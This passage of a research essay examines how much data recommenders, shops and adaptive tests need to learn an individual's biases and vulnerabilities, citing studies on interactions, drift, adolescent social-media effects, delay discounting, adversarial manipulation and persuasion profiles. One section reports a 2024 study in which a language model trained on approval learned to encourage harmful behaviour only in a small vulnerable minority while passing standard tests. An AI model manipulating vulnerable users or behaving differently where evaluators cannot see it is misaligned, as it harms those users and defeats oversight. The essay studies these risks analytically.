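Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, reaches the same factor for experiments on many people. An interaction is the amount by which a treatment's effect differs between two groups. Estimating it takes four averages instead of two, which doubles the standard error. If the treatment adds 25 in one group and 15 in the other, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, half as large. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction,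 and statistically significant estimates of the interaction would average more than three times its true size.

Gelman makes clear that the second half of his argument is an assumption about the world. With effects of 30 and 10, the factor is 4 instead of 16, and with effects of 40 and 0 there is no penalty. Dana and her brother are an example of the 40-and-0 case, because he ignores clocks.

Learning an interest can also involve measuring a difference. Ranking cooking against magic takes two averages from Dana, just as ranking a clock against no clock does, and both follow the 1/gap² law. The factor of four applies when the app can compare one of Dana's averages with something it already knows, such as the population average. In the pooled model, with a between-person spread of 10 points, Dana's own record on cooking counted for more than the population average in the app's estimate after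 25 responses. If people's susceptibilities to an influence have a spread of 5 points, her own record needs 400 responses to count for more than the average effect.

Large susceptibilities take much less data to detect than small ones, so the most unusual people are the easiest to find. Detecting that a clock raises Dana's chance of buying from 5% to 6% would take about 5,600 interactions, as calculated earlier. If the clock raises it from 5% to 20%, about 50 offers are enough, or ten days at five a day.

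### Why old records mislead

Even with years of records, a platform would have trouble inferring Dana's susceptibility from her history without the experiment, because the system chose what to show her based on what it predicted would work.

Suppose the app has made her 200 offers, half in the evening, when she is usually in a mood to buy, and half during the day. Without a clock, she buys on 10% of the evening offers and 2% of the daytime ones, and a clock adds 2 points at either time. The app already uses clocks mostly when sales are likely, so it put one on 90 of the evening offers and only 10 of the daytime ones. On average, she buys on 11.2% of the offers with a clock and 2.8% of those without. Comparing these two rates suggests that clocks add 8.4 points, about four times their real effect. More data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without bringing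 it closer to 2 points.

Statisticians call this confounding. The app can reduce it by comparing evening offers only with other evening offers, but only ten of those had no clock, so the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 points, while the effect is 2 points. The comparison also works only if the app has recorded whatever made the occasions different. The app records the hour, but it may have no record that Dana had just been paid.

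Deciding at random when to show the clock solves the problem, provided the app records the probabilities it used. Thompson sampling already does some of this. But as evidence builds that clocks work on Dana, the app leaves them out less often, and measuring their effect requires occasions both with and without a clock. Once it shows a clock 95% of the time, each further unit of precision takes about five times as much data as it would with an even split. A seller may not mind, since it is already using the clock and no longer needs to know exactly how much it helps.

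### Outcomes that come seldom and late

Many of the outcomes that would make an influence harmful are much rarer than finished clips. For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of interactions. If an influence doubles the rate of an outcome, a recommender needs about 24 occurrences to establish that with 95% confidence, no matter how many interactions pass without one.

Say Dana buys something she can't afford once a month, or twice a month when the app uses clocks. If the app alternates months with and without clocks, it needs about 16 months to observe 24 such purchases, even if it shows her more clips per day.

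The results also arrive late. By the time a bill goes unpaid two weeks after a purchase, a heavy user has watched about 7,000 more clips, and the system cannot easily determine which of them, if any, contributed. Compulsive use is even harder to learn about because it may take months to develop, and most people who slide into it will do so only once or a few times. One person's history therefore contains too few episodes to average, so a platform could learn about this susceptibility only by comparing people, and would then have to guess which of them Dana resembles.

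### A moving target

Dana's responses also change while the app is measuring them. A common remedy is to discount old data, giving each response slightly less weight than the one after it. If every step back in time multiplies the weight by λ, the discounted average is only as precise as an ordinary average of

(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

responses, even if the record goes back for ever. With λ = 0.99, that is 199 responses. The ten-thousandth response improves nothing, because an old one has meanwhile faded out.

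The table assumes that a response loses half its weight in a month. The last column gives the smallest effect whose direction the app could get right 95% of the time if σ = 0.5 and the app shows the influence half the time.

| Responses a day | Usable responses | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 430 | 8 points |
| 90 | about 7,800 | 2 points |
| 500 | about 43,000 | 0.8 points |

With five notifications a day, the app can't detect an effect of less than 8 points, however long Dana keeps it. This limit hardly affects a busy feed. The app could discount old data more slowly, but then it would be averaging Dana's current susceptibilities with earlier ones.

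The trials themselves cause some of the drift, although that calculation treats it as independent of them. A faster feed has no advantage against drift of this kind. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models it. The reward from an option falls each time the system repeats it, by smaller and smaller amounts, and rises back towards its starting level when the system stops showing it. The algorithm has to learn how quickly each option's reward falls and recovers, as well as its starting level.

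Suppose a fresh clock adds 10 percentage points to Dana's chance of buying, and that on consecutive offers the effect falls to 8, 7 and 6.5, approaching 6. Each offer without the clock halves the accumulated loss, so one such offer raises the effect from 6 back to 8, and a second raises it to 9. An app that shows the clock with every offer will eventually measure an effect of 6 points, while one that shows it with every second offer will measure 8.7. Each figure is correct for its own schedule, but neither measures the effect the clock would have if the app saved it for special occasions.

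It is less clear how much people drift in practice. In the comics experiment, Liu and colleagues showed 40 people the five series in rotation and 38 people the same strips in blocks of ten. Rotation raised the average rating for three of the five series. When the researchers split participants by reading habit, those who read comics less than daily preferred rotation, by 0.6 to 1.5 points depending on the series, while daily readers preferred blocks, by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

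If that split is real, an app would have to learn how each person tires as well as what each person likes, but it may not be real. Each condition had only 16 or 17 daily readers. They rated all five series higher in blocks, which would also happen if that group happened to include a few generous raters. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled single ratings as if ratings by the same person were unrelated. The sequences were also fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how much a bandit's own choices would shift people's tastes.

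### Measuring people one at a time

Communication researchers have tried to estimate individual susceptibilities directly by repeatedly asking the same adolescents how they feel and whether they have just used social media. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) surveyed 63 Dutch adolescents aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week and collected 2,155 reports, about 34 per person. On average, the adolescents felt neither better nor worse after passive use (looking at posts and messages without replying). But the individual estimates ranged from −0.24 to 0.68 on a standardized scale, and the researchers concluded that 46% of the adolescents felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different.

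Results differed for other outcomes. Valkenburg et al. (2021), in *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem*, found that social media use had no effect or a very small one on self-esteem for 88% of adolescents, a positive effect for 4% and a negative effect for 8%. Adolescents were much more alike in how their self-esteem varied with the pleasantness of their experiences. In *Adolescents' social media experiences and their self-esteem*, from the same year, better experiences went with higher self-esteem for 78% of adolescents and with lower self-esteem for 3%. For an influence like that, the population average would be a good guide to most people.

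The preprint *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* (Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski, 2025) reanalysed the data from the 63 adolescents and calculated a margin of error for each person's estimate. Only one adolescent's effect was clearly larger than 0.14 points on the seven-point happiness scale, roughly the smallest change a person would notice. The other 62 results were inconclusive, which doesn't mean there was no effect.

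A susceptibility is harder to learn because it has to be estimated as a difference, here between a person's reports after passive social media use and their other reports. Single reports varied by about one point around the person's usual level, and the adolescents had used social media passively before two thirds of them. With 34 reports, the standard error of one person's difference is therefore roughly 0.37 points, almost as large as the estimated spread of 0.42 points in true effects between people.

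Yet the same reanalysis found good evidence that people differ. It estimated that 23% of the population feel noticeably worse after passive use (range 8% to 39%) and that 53% feel better. A week of reports from each of 63 people was therefore enough to estimate, very roughly, how common each kind of susceptibility is, but far too little to tell who has which. Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *How should we investigate variation* that variation across a group does not justify conclusions about its members.

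Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) reply in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects* that their later studies asked for 126 reports per person and tested each person's effect for significance. In their experience, when a participant has fewer than 50 reports, only standardized effects of 0.20 or more reach significance. In a study of 387 adolescents, they counted 20% as feeling worse after browsing and 20% as feeling better, but only a minority of those individual effects were statistically significant.

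Longer records bring back the problem of drift. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, surveyed 297 adolescents in two three-week rounds, six months apart. Their usual levels of happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends were stable, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.73 between the rounds, but the effects of social media on those feelings correlated at only 0.05 to 0.25. Depending on the outcome, 49% to 68% of the adolescents changed category between the rounds, such as from "negative effect" to "no effect".

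Noise must explain some of the gap in stability between levels and susceptibilities. The adolescents completed an average of 97 questionnaires in the first round and 73 in the second, which leaves a standard error of about 0.1 on each person's standardized effect, as large as the differences between people. By a rough calculation, even unchanged effects would have correlated at only 0.4 to 0.6 between rounds. The observed correlations are lower, so some of the change is probably real, but the first COVID-19 lockdown fell between the rounds and the researchers had also changed how they measured social media use.

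Social media may affect the same person in opposite ways. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2026), a 100-day study, found that for 13.6% of adolescents, social media use harmed one aspect of mental health while benefiting another. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, whereas Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none.

None of these studies varied social media use at random, so feeling happy may have led people to browse instead of the reverse. A recommender can randomize what it shows, and a heavy user supplies 2,155 responses in less than five days. But those responses are finished clips and swipes, not reports of how the user felt. To get those reports, the company would have to ask users, and it would then collect only a few a day from each, as researchers do.

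### Does the recommender need the difference at all?

All of this assumes that the system is designed to measure a susceptibility. A system designed to maximize engagement, such as viewing time, only has to learn what keeps Dana watching. If a weakness of hers makes her watch longer, the system can learn it as it would any other level.

Suppose Dana can't look away from clips about people losing their homes, even though they leave her anxious. She finishes 80% of them, compared with 40% of other clips. About seven clips of each kind are enough to establish that difference with 95% confidence. This requires no data on whether the clips upset her or how her evening would have gone without them. The app's records would show the same pattern if she loved cooking and finished 80% of cooking clips.

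*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with inconsistent preferences. One part of her decides on impulse, from moment to moment, whether to go on, while another part has longer-term goals and would sometimes rather stop. The platform in the model wants her to be better off, but it can observe only her engagement. From that alone, it can't tell whether a long session means that she is getting a lot out of it or that the impulsive part keeps reaching for the next item while the other part gets almost nothing.

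A recommender can learn from little data which kind of clip keeps a person watching longer. If there is a 10% chance that Dana closes the app after each cooking clip, and a 2% chance after each clip of a more compulsive kind, her sessions will last 10 clips on average with the first kind and 50 with the second. About five sessions of each are enough to show the difference, which is some 300 clips in all, as many as a heavy user watches in a day. The app can therefore find clips that Dana has trouble putting down without ever estimating what they do to her.

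The shortcut also removes most of the other obstacles. Viewing time data is plentiful and available immediately, so the app doesn't have to wait for a rare or delayed outcome. It can track drift from which clips Dana finishes this week. It still has to try different clips to avoid being misled by its own records, but it has to do that to learn interests too.

Some weaknesses make people watch, scroll or return, such as difficulty stopping at night, a pull towards clips that alarm or enrage, or a need to see how something ends. The system can find even these only if its description of clips captures what the relevant clips have in common. That may be why liking sad videos on every subject had no visible effect on the feed in Le and colleagues' test.

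Viewing time is much less informative about weaknesses that affect spending, belief or mood. If a political clip changes Dana's mind without holding her attention any longer, a system that maximizes viewing time gets no signal from the change. A shop that maximizes sales does get a signal from the countdown clock, but only as often as she buys something. If a feed makes her miserable without changing how long she watches, the viewing-time system has no basis for showing it more or less often.

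Current engagement can even mislead a platform about future engagement. In the model of inconsistent preferences, a platform can make changes that raise a user's engagement step by step until the reflective part of her decides that the platform isn't worth using and she quits "cold turkey". Quitting is rare, comes late and happens about once per user, so a system that learns only from Dana's viewing time would get no warning from her before she left.

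## What can be learned about one person's biases in a single session?

A feed that records viewing time gets useful data about a person's biases only when revealing clips come up. A system that chooses its questions can learn much faster. Psychologists and economists have built such systems to measure people's biases within minutes.

### Choosing the next question

Some people would rather have $400 today than $800 in a year, and others would wait. The tendency to value money less the later it arrives is called delay discounting. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, note that it is linked to financial decisions and to addiction, so someone looking for a person's weak points might well start there. They use a standard model, in which an amount A after a delay D is worth

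V = A / (1 + kD)

today. The discounting rate k is high for people who strongly prefer money sooner.

Adaptive design measures k by asking, at each step, the question that it expects to reduce uncertainty most. Suppose a system considers only three values for Dana, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50 per month, and treats them as equally likely. It offers her $400 now or $800 in a year. People don't always take the option they value more, so the model converts the difference in value into a probability:

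P(takes the money now) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(V − 400)))

Here V is what the delayed $800 is worth to her, and β measures how consistently she chooses. If β is 0.01 per dollar and Dana takes the $400, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities as follows:

| | k = 0.02 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value today of $800 in a year | $645 | $364 | $114 |
| Chance of taking $400 now | 8% | 59% | 95% |
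| Probability before the answer | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Probability after the answer | 4.9% | 36.5% | 58.6% |

The system chose $400 by calculating, for each possible offer, how much uncertainty about Dana's k would remain on average after her answer. With three equally likely values, the uncertainty starts at 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The $400 offer removes 0.44 bits on average, more than any other multiple of $100. An offer of $790 would remove only 0.09 bits, because Dana would probably take it whatever her k. After her first answer, the most informative offer drops to $300. If she takes that too, the probability that her k is 0.50 rises to 80%.

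### Reliable within minutes

The system that Ahn and colleagues tested covers many more values of k, estimates β as well, and chooses both the delay and the immediate amount. They gave it to 58 students on two visits about a month apart. On each visit, the students completed two rounds of 42 questions so the researchers could measure test-retest reliability, which is how well repeated measurements of the same people agree. A reliability of 1 means that two measurements match perfectly.

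With the adaptive method, the students' within-visit reliability passed 0.9 after seven questions on the first visit and six on the second. A conventional "staircase" method, which raises or lowers the immediate amount by a fixed rule, did not reach 0.9 in 42 questions on the first visit and needed 39 on the second. Among 35 patients in treatment for substance use, the adaptive method needed 11 questions and the staircase method needed 27. In an online sample of 808 people, the adaptive method needed 11. Ahn and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.95 or more within 10 to 20 questions, or one to two minutes, although the students needed 24 questions on their first visit.

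Those figures describe agreement within a single sitting. Between visits a month apart, reliability levelled off at about 0.8 within ten questions, so much of the remaining disagreement probably reflects changes in the people rather than too few questions. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers left out participants who answered very inconsistently, including 71 of the 808.

A person's patience can change with how recently they have eaten. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* describes an experiment in which the same people answered 35 adaptively chosen questions about each of three rewards (money, food and music downloads), both when they had fasted and when they had not. Hunger made them less patient, even about rewards they couldn't eat. A system that measured Dana's patience just before dinner might get a precise answer that no longer held an hour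 later.

A shop could ask much the same questions by charging extra for faster delivery. But if Dana orders twice a month, ten answers take five months. Adaptive design reduces the number of questions but doesn't shorten the wait between them. The most informative questions are also the ones she is nearly undecided about, and Ahn and colleagues warn that such questions can tire and frustrate people. A shop may also prefer to make offers she is more likely to accept.

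### Losses, gains and mistaken answers

*Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2019) applied the same principle to risk. Its method, DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation), offers a choice between a sure amount and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. It uses the answers to estimate how strongly a person avoids risk and how much a loss weighs relative to an equal gain. The second quantity, λ, is 2 for someone who feels a $10 loss as strongly as a $20 gain. Such a person would normally refuse an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. People with λ below 1 are "loss tolerant" and accept some gambles that lose money on average.

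DOSE keeps some probability on every possible value, so later answers can outweigh a mistake. With a simpler method that halved the range of possible values after every answer, one careless early reply would permanently rule out the true value. DOSE also estimates how consistently the person chooses. According to *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, its estimates in simulations were about twice as accurate as those of established methods.

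Chapman and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who answered the same questions twice, six months apart, for real money. Attitudes to loss were nearly as stable as attitudes to risk and delay. About half of the participants were loss tolerant, compared with 10% of 369 students who took almost the same survey. A recommender with a population model based on the student samples common in this research would therefore start with wrong estimates for a large share of its users.

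Loss tolerance was more common among people who were older, poorer or less educated. The researchers point out that this tolerance could make them easier targets for financial products that profit from overoptimism. Their argument is theoretical, since they surveyed people's attitudes and didn't try to sell anyone such a product.

### Why strong effects can measure people badly

Discounting and loss tolerance are relatively easy to measure in one person because people differ a lot in both. Many well-known biases are harder to measure in individuals, even though they are easy to demonstrate in a group. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) cites a project in which every laboratory that tried to reproduce this effect succeeded, but that doesn't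 mean the task can be used to identify who is most prone to it.

Reliability, in the sense of ranking people consistently, depends on how much they differ:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + noise variance + variance between sessions)

The last term covers shifts that affect everybody, such as practice. Without it, the formula gives the weight w that the pooled model put on Dana's own data. If everyone responds almost identically, the variance between people is close to zero, and so is reliability, even when noise is low. This uniformity makes the average effect easier to detect, but it leaves almost no differences by which to rank individuals.

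Hedge and colleagues gave seven standard tasks to three groups of 40 to 60 students and repeated them three weeks later. Most tasks had over 600 trials. The reliability of the Stroop effect was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. People also recognize a large letter faster than the small letters that make it up. This effect was strong in both sessions, but its reliability was zero.

Part of the problem is that the score is the difference between two measurements. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it, and the effect is how much slower they are when those arrows point the other way. In the first group, response times had reliabilities of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtraction reduced the noise in a person's score from 24 milliseconds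 on matching trials to 15, but the published figures imply that it reduced the spread between people much more, from roughly 40 milliseconds to 12. Some people are faster than others overall, and subtraction removes that difference and, with it, much of the spread.

Similarly, if countdown clocks hurry nearly all of an app's customers by about the same amount, ranking those customers by their susceptibility to the clocks would mostly reflect noise.

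Better tasks can make estimates of one person's biases more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that flanker and Stroop tasks gave reliable individual estimates in under 100 trials when they were altered so that people had to process the conflicting information. Repeating the measurement on another day can also help. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that, in over 250 people tested across several days, reliability rose with the number of trials, though a stable trait might take more than one session to measure.

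### An adversary trained on other people

A system may not need a reliable measurement of each person to influence them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to predict the choices of people doing a task under normal conditions. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's simulated choices towards a target. Training the adversary on real people would have been too slow because it needed so many trials. Finally, they used the adversary on new participants recruited online.

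| Task | People whose data trained the model | New participants facing the adversary | Adversary followed each person's choices? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Yes | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% with no steering |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | No | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 (profit), 155 (fairness) | Yes | Higher profit or a smaller gap in earnings, according to the goal |

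In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a cent. The adversary had to make them prefer one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. It did this largely by putting rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. In one simulation, the player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards on exactly those turns.

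In the second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. It put more of the rare ones near the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that participants didn't become alert to them. This led to 2.2 more errors per person, an increase of about a quarter.

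The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could pass any amount to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. A version trained for profit repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early, it repaid up to 75% to draw out more. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second version, trained to equalize earnings, left a significantly smaller gap between the players than the random partner did, so the method could also serve a benign purpose.

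### What the adversary knew about each participant

The adversary relied almost entirely on data from other people. Its strategy and its model of human choice were fixed before a new participant arrived. In the first and third tasks, only the model's running summary of that person's choices and rewards changed during play. Dezfouli and colleagues tried summaries of three to ten numbers and used whichever size predicted behaviour best. Ten rounds of an investment game can be enough to decide which part of a ready-made strategy to use, though they are far too few to discover a strategy by trial and error.

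Much of this summary probably records where the person is in the game, such as whether the last choice was rewarded, so it isn't a measurement of a lasting weakness. In the second task, the adversary had no information about the individual and gave everyone a schedule from the same fixed policy, which makes it a universal method. No task was run both with and without tracking, so the results don't show how much the personal information added.

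The researchers also trained an adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data, which gives an idea of how much the population data helped. Against the model of human choice, this adversary drew 58% of choices to the target, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that model. The latter did somewhat worse with real participants, at 70%, perhaps because the new participants came from a different pool.

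The stakes were tiny, at a cent per reward in the first task and a cent per unit in the third. Each adversary also controlled everything its participants saw in a simple task with few possible moves. A feed competes with everything else in a person's life, and no one has a model of what Dana does in the evening that is as good as the model of how participants chose between two squares.

### Recognizing a vulnerable minority

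In the Dezfouli experiments, the designers chose the target. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model rewarded only for approval would learn to target vulnerable people. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, answered simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the first model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the result, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

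In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who felt tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Each conversation began with a description of the user. Users whose description suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot approved when the therapist encouraged them to give in, while users whose description suggested they were independent approved of sound advice.

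Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to give appropriate advice to the rest. It gave opposite advice in two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character. The description didn't have to mention gullibility, because the model could also learn from other differences between the groups. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, a model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

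Each conversation lasted a single exchange, so the model could not experiment on the individual user and had to recognize the vulnerability from the opening text. It had already learned in training which descriptions went with approval for which replies. The same arithmetic shows how few cues it can take to match a user to a known type in this way. If 2% of users have a vulnerability, the initial odds against it are 49 to 1. Suppose each of several independent cues is ten times as common among vulnerable users as among others. Two cues raise the probability to 67%, and three raise it to 95%. If each cue is only one and a half times as common, reaching 95% takes 17 cues.

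A system trained for approval may not need to be 95% sure that a user is vulnerable. If encouraging a vulnerable user gains as much approval as encouraging anyone else loses, encouragement raises expected approval once the probability that the user is vulnerable passes one half. Two strong cues would then be enough. The system would need a large amount of data from the population rather than from the individual, and a platform with a million users would have 20,000 people in a 2% minority to learn from.

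It is uncertain how far this carries over to real users. The 2% was a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. A language model wrote the descriptions to suggest one character or the other, and the user's assigned type determined the simulated feedback. Real people may show only faint signs of their weaknesses, hide them, or give no feedback. The experiment also covers only a vulnerability that earlier users had shown many times.

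Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful replies. They didn't test it on people, because repeated deployment would have been costly and, in these settings, possibly unethical. As support, they cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators. But they also note that a model normally has no information about the paid evaluators who rate it. It can therefore learn only what works on evaluators in general.

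## Have deployed systems learned individual susceptibilities?

A system can learn what works on a particular person, rather than only on people in general, by keeping a persuasion profile, a record of which influence strategies work on each user. To build one, it has to recognise the user when they return, make the same request in several ways, and measure whether each attempt worked. Since about 2011, researchers have tried this in working services, mostly to sell products or to get people to exercise.

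### Strategies that work on average and backfire on some people

A profile is useful only if the same strategy affects people differently. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, measured this by exposing the same people to the same strategies repeatedly. In their first experiment, 179 students rated science fiction novels on four ten-point questions, such as how likely they were to buy the book. Each book's description appeared below a reason the book had supposedly been chosen. The reason either appealed to consensus ("Over a million copies sold!"), authority or scarcity, or was neutral. Each student saw two books with each kind of reason.

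On average, consensus and authority raised the ratings, while scarcity had no clear effect. But the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students (95% confidence interval 36% to 45%). If these estimates follow a normal curve, their standard deviation was about four and a half times the average effect.

The 41% figure is probably too high, as the researchers expected. Each student's estimate rests on only two books per strategy, so a dislike of both books, or a passing mood, would make a student look resistant to the strategy. Only 23 students, or 13%, showed a statistically significant negative effect. Chance would produce four or five of those if consensus had no effect on anyone, so some people probably do react against a message that works on most others.

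The students also differed in which strategy worked on them. A statistical model with a separate effect for each strategy fitted the ratings better than one in which students differed only in how easy they were to persuade overall, so a profile needs several numbers per person. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of the differences, so a system would have to learn most of them from behaviour.

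In the second experiment, 70 students rated 18 books in a mock online bookshop, in three sessions about a week apart. The differences between students persisted from week to week, so moods can't explain most of them. The bookshop had no neutral messages, so the experiment can't show whom a strategy put off. Some of the measured differences may also reflect students who rate every book generously.

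### Learning from nine reminders

*Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) reports the fullest field test of a persuasion profile, at a service that encouraged people to be more active. Customers wore a small motion sensor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. The service emailed a reminder after three days without an upload and another after six. If neither worked, it sent no more until the customer had uploaded again.

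A reminder could be plain, or it could include a persuasive sentence or two. The authority version said that experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads, the consensus version mentioned the thousands of people who connect every week, and the scarcity version urged the customer not to miss out. The researchers randomly assigned new customers to one of four groups:

- The first group always got the plain reminder.
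- The second always got an authority message, the type that 80 people had rated most motivating in a pretest.
- The third got a random type each time.
- The fourth got whichever type an adaptive system chose.

The adaptive system used Thompson sampling, with a separate range of plausible success rates for each customer and each message type. It counted a reminder as a success if the customer uploaded within 24 hours of opening it. It identified customers only by an anonymous code and had no information about their age, sex or health.

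It also began with almost no opinion about any of them. For a yes-or-no response, the variance of a starting belief with mean μ is

variance = μ(1 − μ) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of observations the belief is worth. For authority, the researchers set the mean to 0.52 and the variance to 0.1, which makes M about 1.5. The other three types had means between 0.39 and 0.50, and M was between 1.4 and 1.5 for them too. A single authority email that failed would therefore lower the system's estimate for that customer from 52% to 31%, and a single success would raise it to 71%.

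Only about a quarter of the reminders succeeded, so the starting beliefs were far too optimistic. An untried type would usually look better than one that had just failed, and the system would have spent many of its first reminders trying the different types. Other customers' responses would have given better starting beliefs, but Kaptein and van Halteren had none for these messages and relied on the pretest ratings.

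Customers in the adaptive group received an average of 9.4 reminders, or between two and three of each type. Suppose consensus messages work on Dana 40% of the time and authority messages 20%, a large difference. After two emails of each type, there is a 46% chance that consensus is ahead, a 39% chance that the two are tied, and a 15% chance that authority is ahead. By the formula for two options, ranking them correctly with 95% confidence takes about 27 emails of each type.

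The formulas for pooled data show how much a perfectly informed starting belief would have helped. If response rates to each type have a between-person spread of 10 percentage points, the best of four types that are equally effective on average is about 10 points better than average for a given customer. After nine responses, a customer's own results for a type should get only about a tenth of the weight in the estimate, and the system can gain about 3 of those 10 points. That gain would start with the tenth reminder, but the average customer had already received their last reminder by then. With a spread of 5 points, the gain is less than one point.

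### Did the adaptive reminders work better?

The trial ran for six months in 2011 and covered 1,129 customers.

| Reminders | Average success | Customers who dropped out | Odds of success at the tenth reminder, relative to adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.5% | 25.1% | 0.68 |
| Best pretested | 24.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 |
| Random | 25.6% | 20.8% | 0.79 |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% | 1 |

The plain reminder had the highest average success, though the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for the adaptive system is in the last column, which comes from the researchers' model of how success declined as customers received more reminders. The decline was slowest in the adaptive group. For a typical customer two months into the service, the fitted model implies that the tenth reminder succeeds about 12% of the time if adaptive and 9% if plain.

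The adaptive group's decline was significantly slower than that of the plain-reminder group (p = .017) or the pretested-reminder group (p = .006), but not significantly slower than that of the random-message group (p = .13). Only the comparison with the random group tests whether learning helped, because customers in the other two groups kept getting the same kind of message. People may tire of repetition, so a system could beat both groups just by varying its messages. The estimates suggest that variety alone accounts for about two fifths of the adaptive system's advantage over the plain reminder and nearly half of its advantage over the pretested one.

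Dropout followed a similar pattern. Fewer customers stopped uploading in the two groups with varied messages, but the adaptive group did little better than the random one (p = .66), and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial may have been too small to detect what the system learned. If the true difference from random messages is as large as the estimate, the trial would have needed more than three times as many customers to have an 80% chance of a significant result. There were also individual differences for the system to learn, because the researchers' model fitted the data better when it let each customer respond differently to each strategy.

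Two features of the analysis make the result less certain. The model assumes that all four groups started from the same success rate, although the plain reminder's high average suggests it may have started higher. The analysis also covers only customers who received at least three reminders, which leaves out anyone who ignored the first two and never came back.

### Adaptive selling in online shops

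Studies of online shops report clearer benefits. In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein (2011) built persuasion profiles for a shop's customers and reported that the adaptive system brought in more revenue than a non-adaptive version. He believed it was the first working system of its kind. *Dynamically Adapting Sales Influence Tactics in E-Commerce* also reports a field experiment in which adapting to individual customers' responses raised revenue. In *Automated adaptive selling*, Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen found adaptive selling more effective than non-adaptive selling across three field studies.

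Comparing an adaptive system with a fixed one isn't enough to show that the adaptive system learned about individuals. It might have done better because it varied its messages, or because it found the message that worked best on customers in general. To separate these explanations, a shop would need two more groups of customers, one that gets random messages and one that gets whichever message currently works best overall.

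In *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, Kaptein and colleagues describe three systems they deployed in the field, mainly to show how designers can meet the practical requirements of such systems.

### Testing whether personalization was luck

HeartSteps, a phone app for people with mildly raised blood pressure, made far more decisions per person than the email system. Five times a day, it decided whether to send a suggestion to be active, and it measured the result by the user's step count over the next half hour. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 90 days of app use for each of 91 participants, or up to 450 decisions per person.

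The app ran a form of Thompson sampling separately for each participant, with priors from a pilot study. For the first week, it sent suggestions at a fixed rate while it collected data. It then sent them more often when it predicted they would help, but kept the probability of sending one between 20% and 80%.

Chance can produce forecasts that look like clear evidence of learning, as some participants' forecasts did. After a few days, one person's forecast had risen above zero and stayed there, as if the app had learned that suggestions always helped. Successive forecasts share most of their data, so an early run of luck can affect all the later ones. Suppose that suggestions do nothing, and that the forecast is the difference between a person's average results with and without them so far. The arcsine law, a classical result on random walks, implies that the forecast would spend at least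 90% of a long trial on the same side of zero for about 41% of people.

The researchers therefore tested how often the HeartSteps algorithm would produce such patterns by chance:

1. They scored each participant by the share of the time that the forecast was positive. They called a participant "interesting" if the share was at least 90% or at most 10%.
2. They fitted a model of each participant's step counts, then set the effect of suggestions to zero. They kept the participant's recorded situations and the variation in steps that the model couldn't explain.
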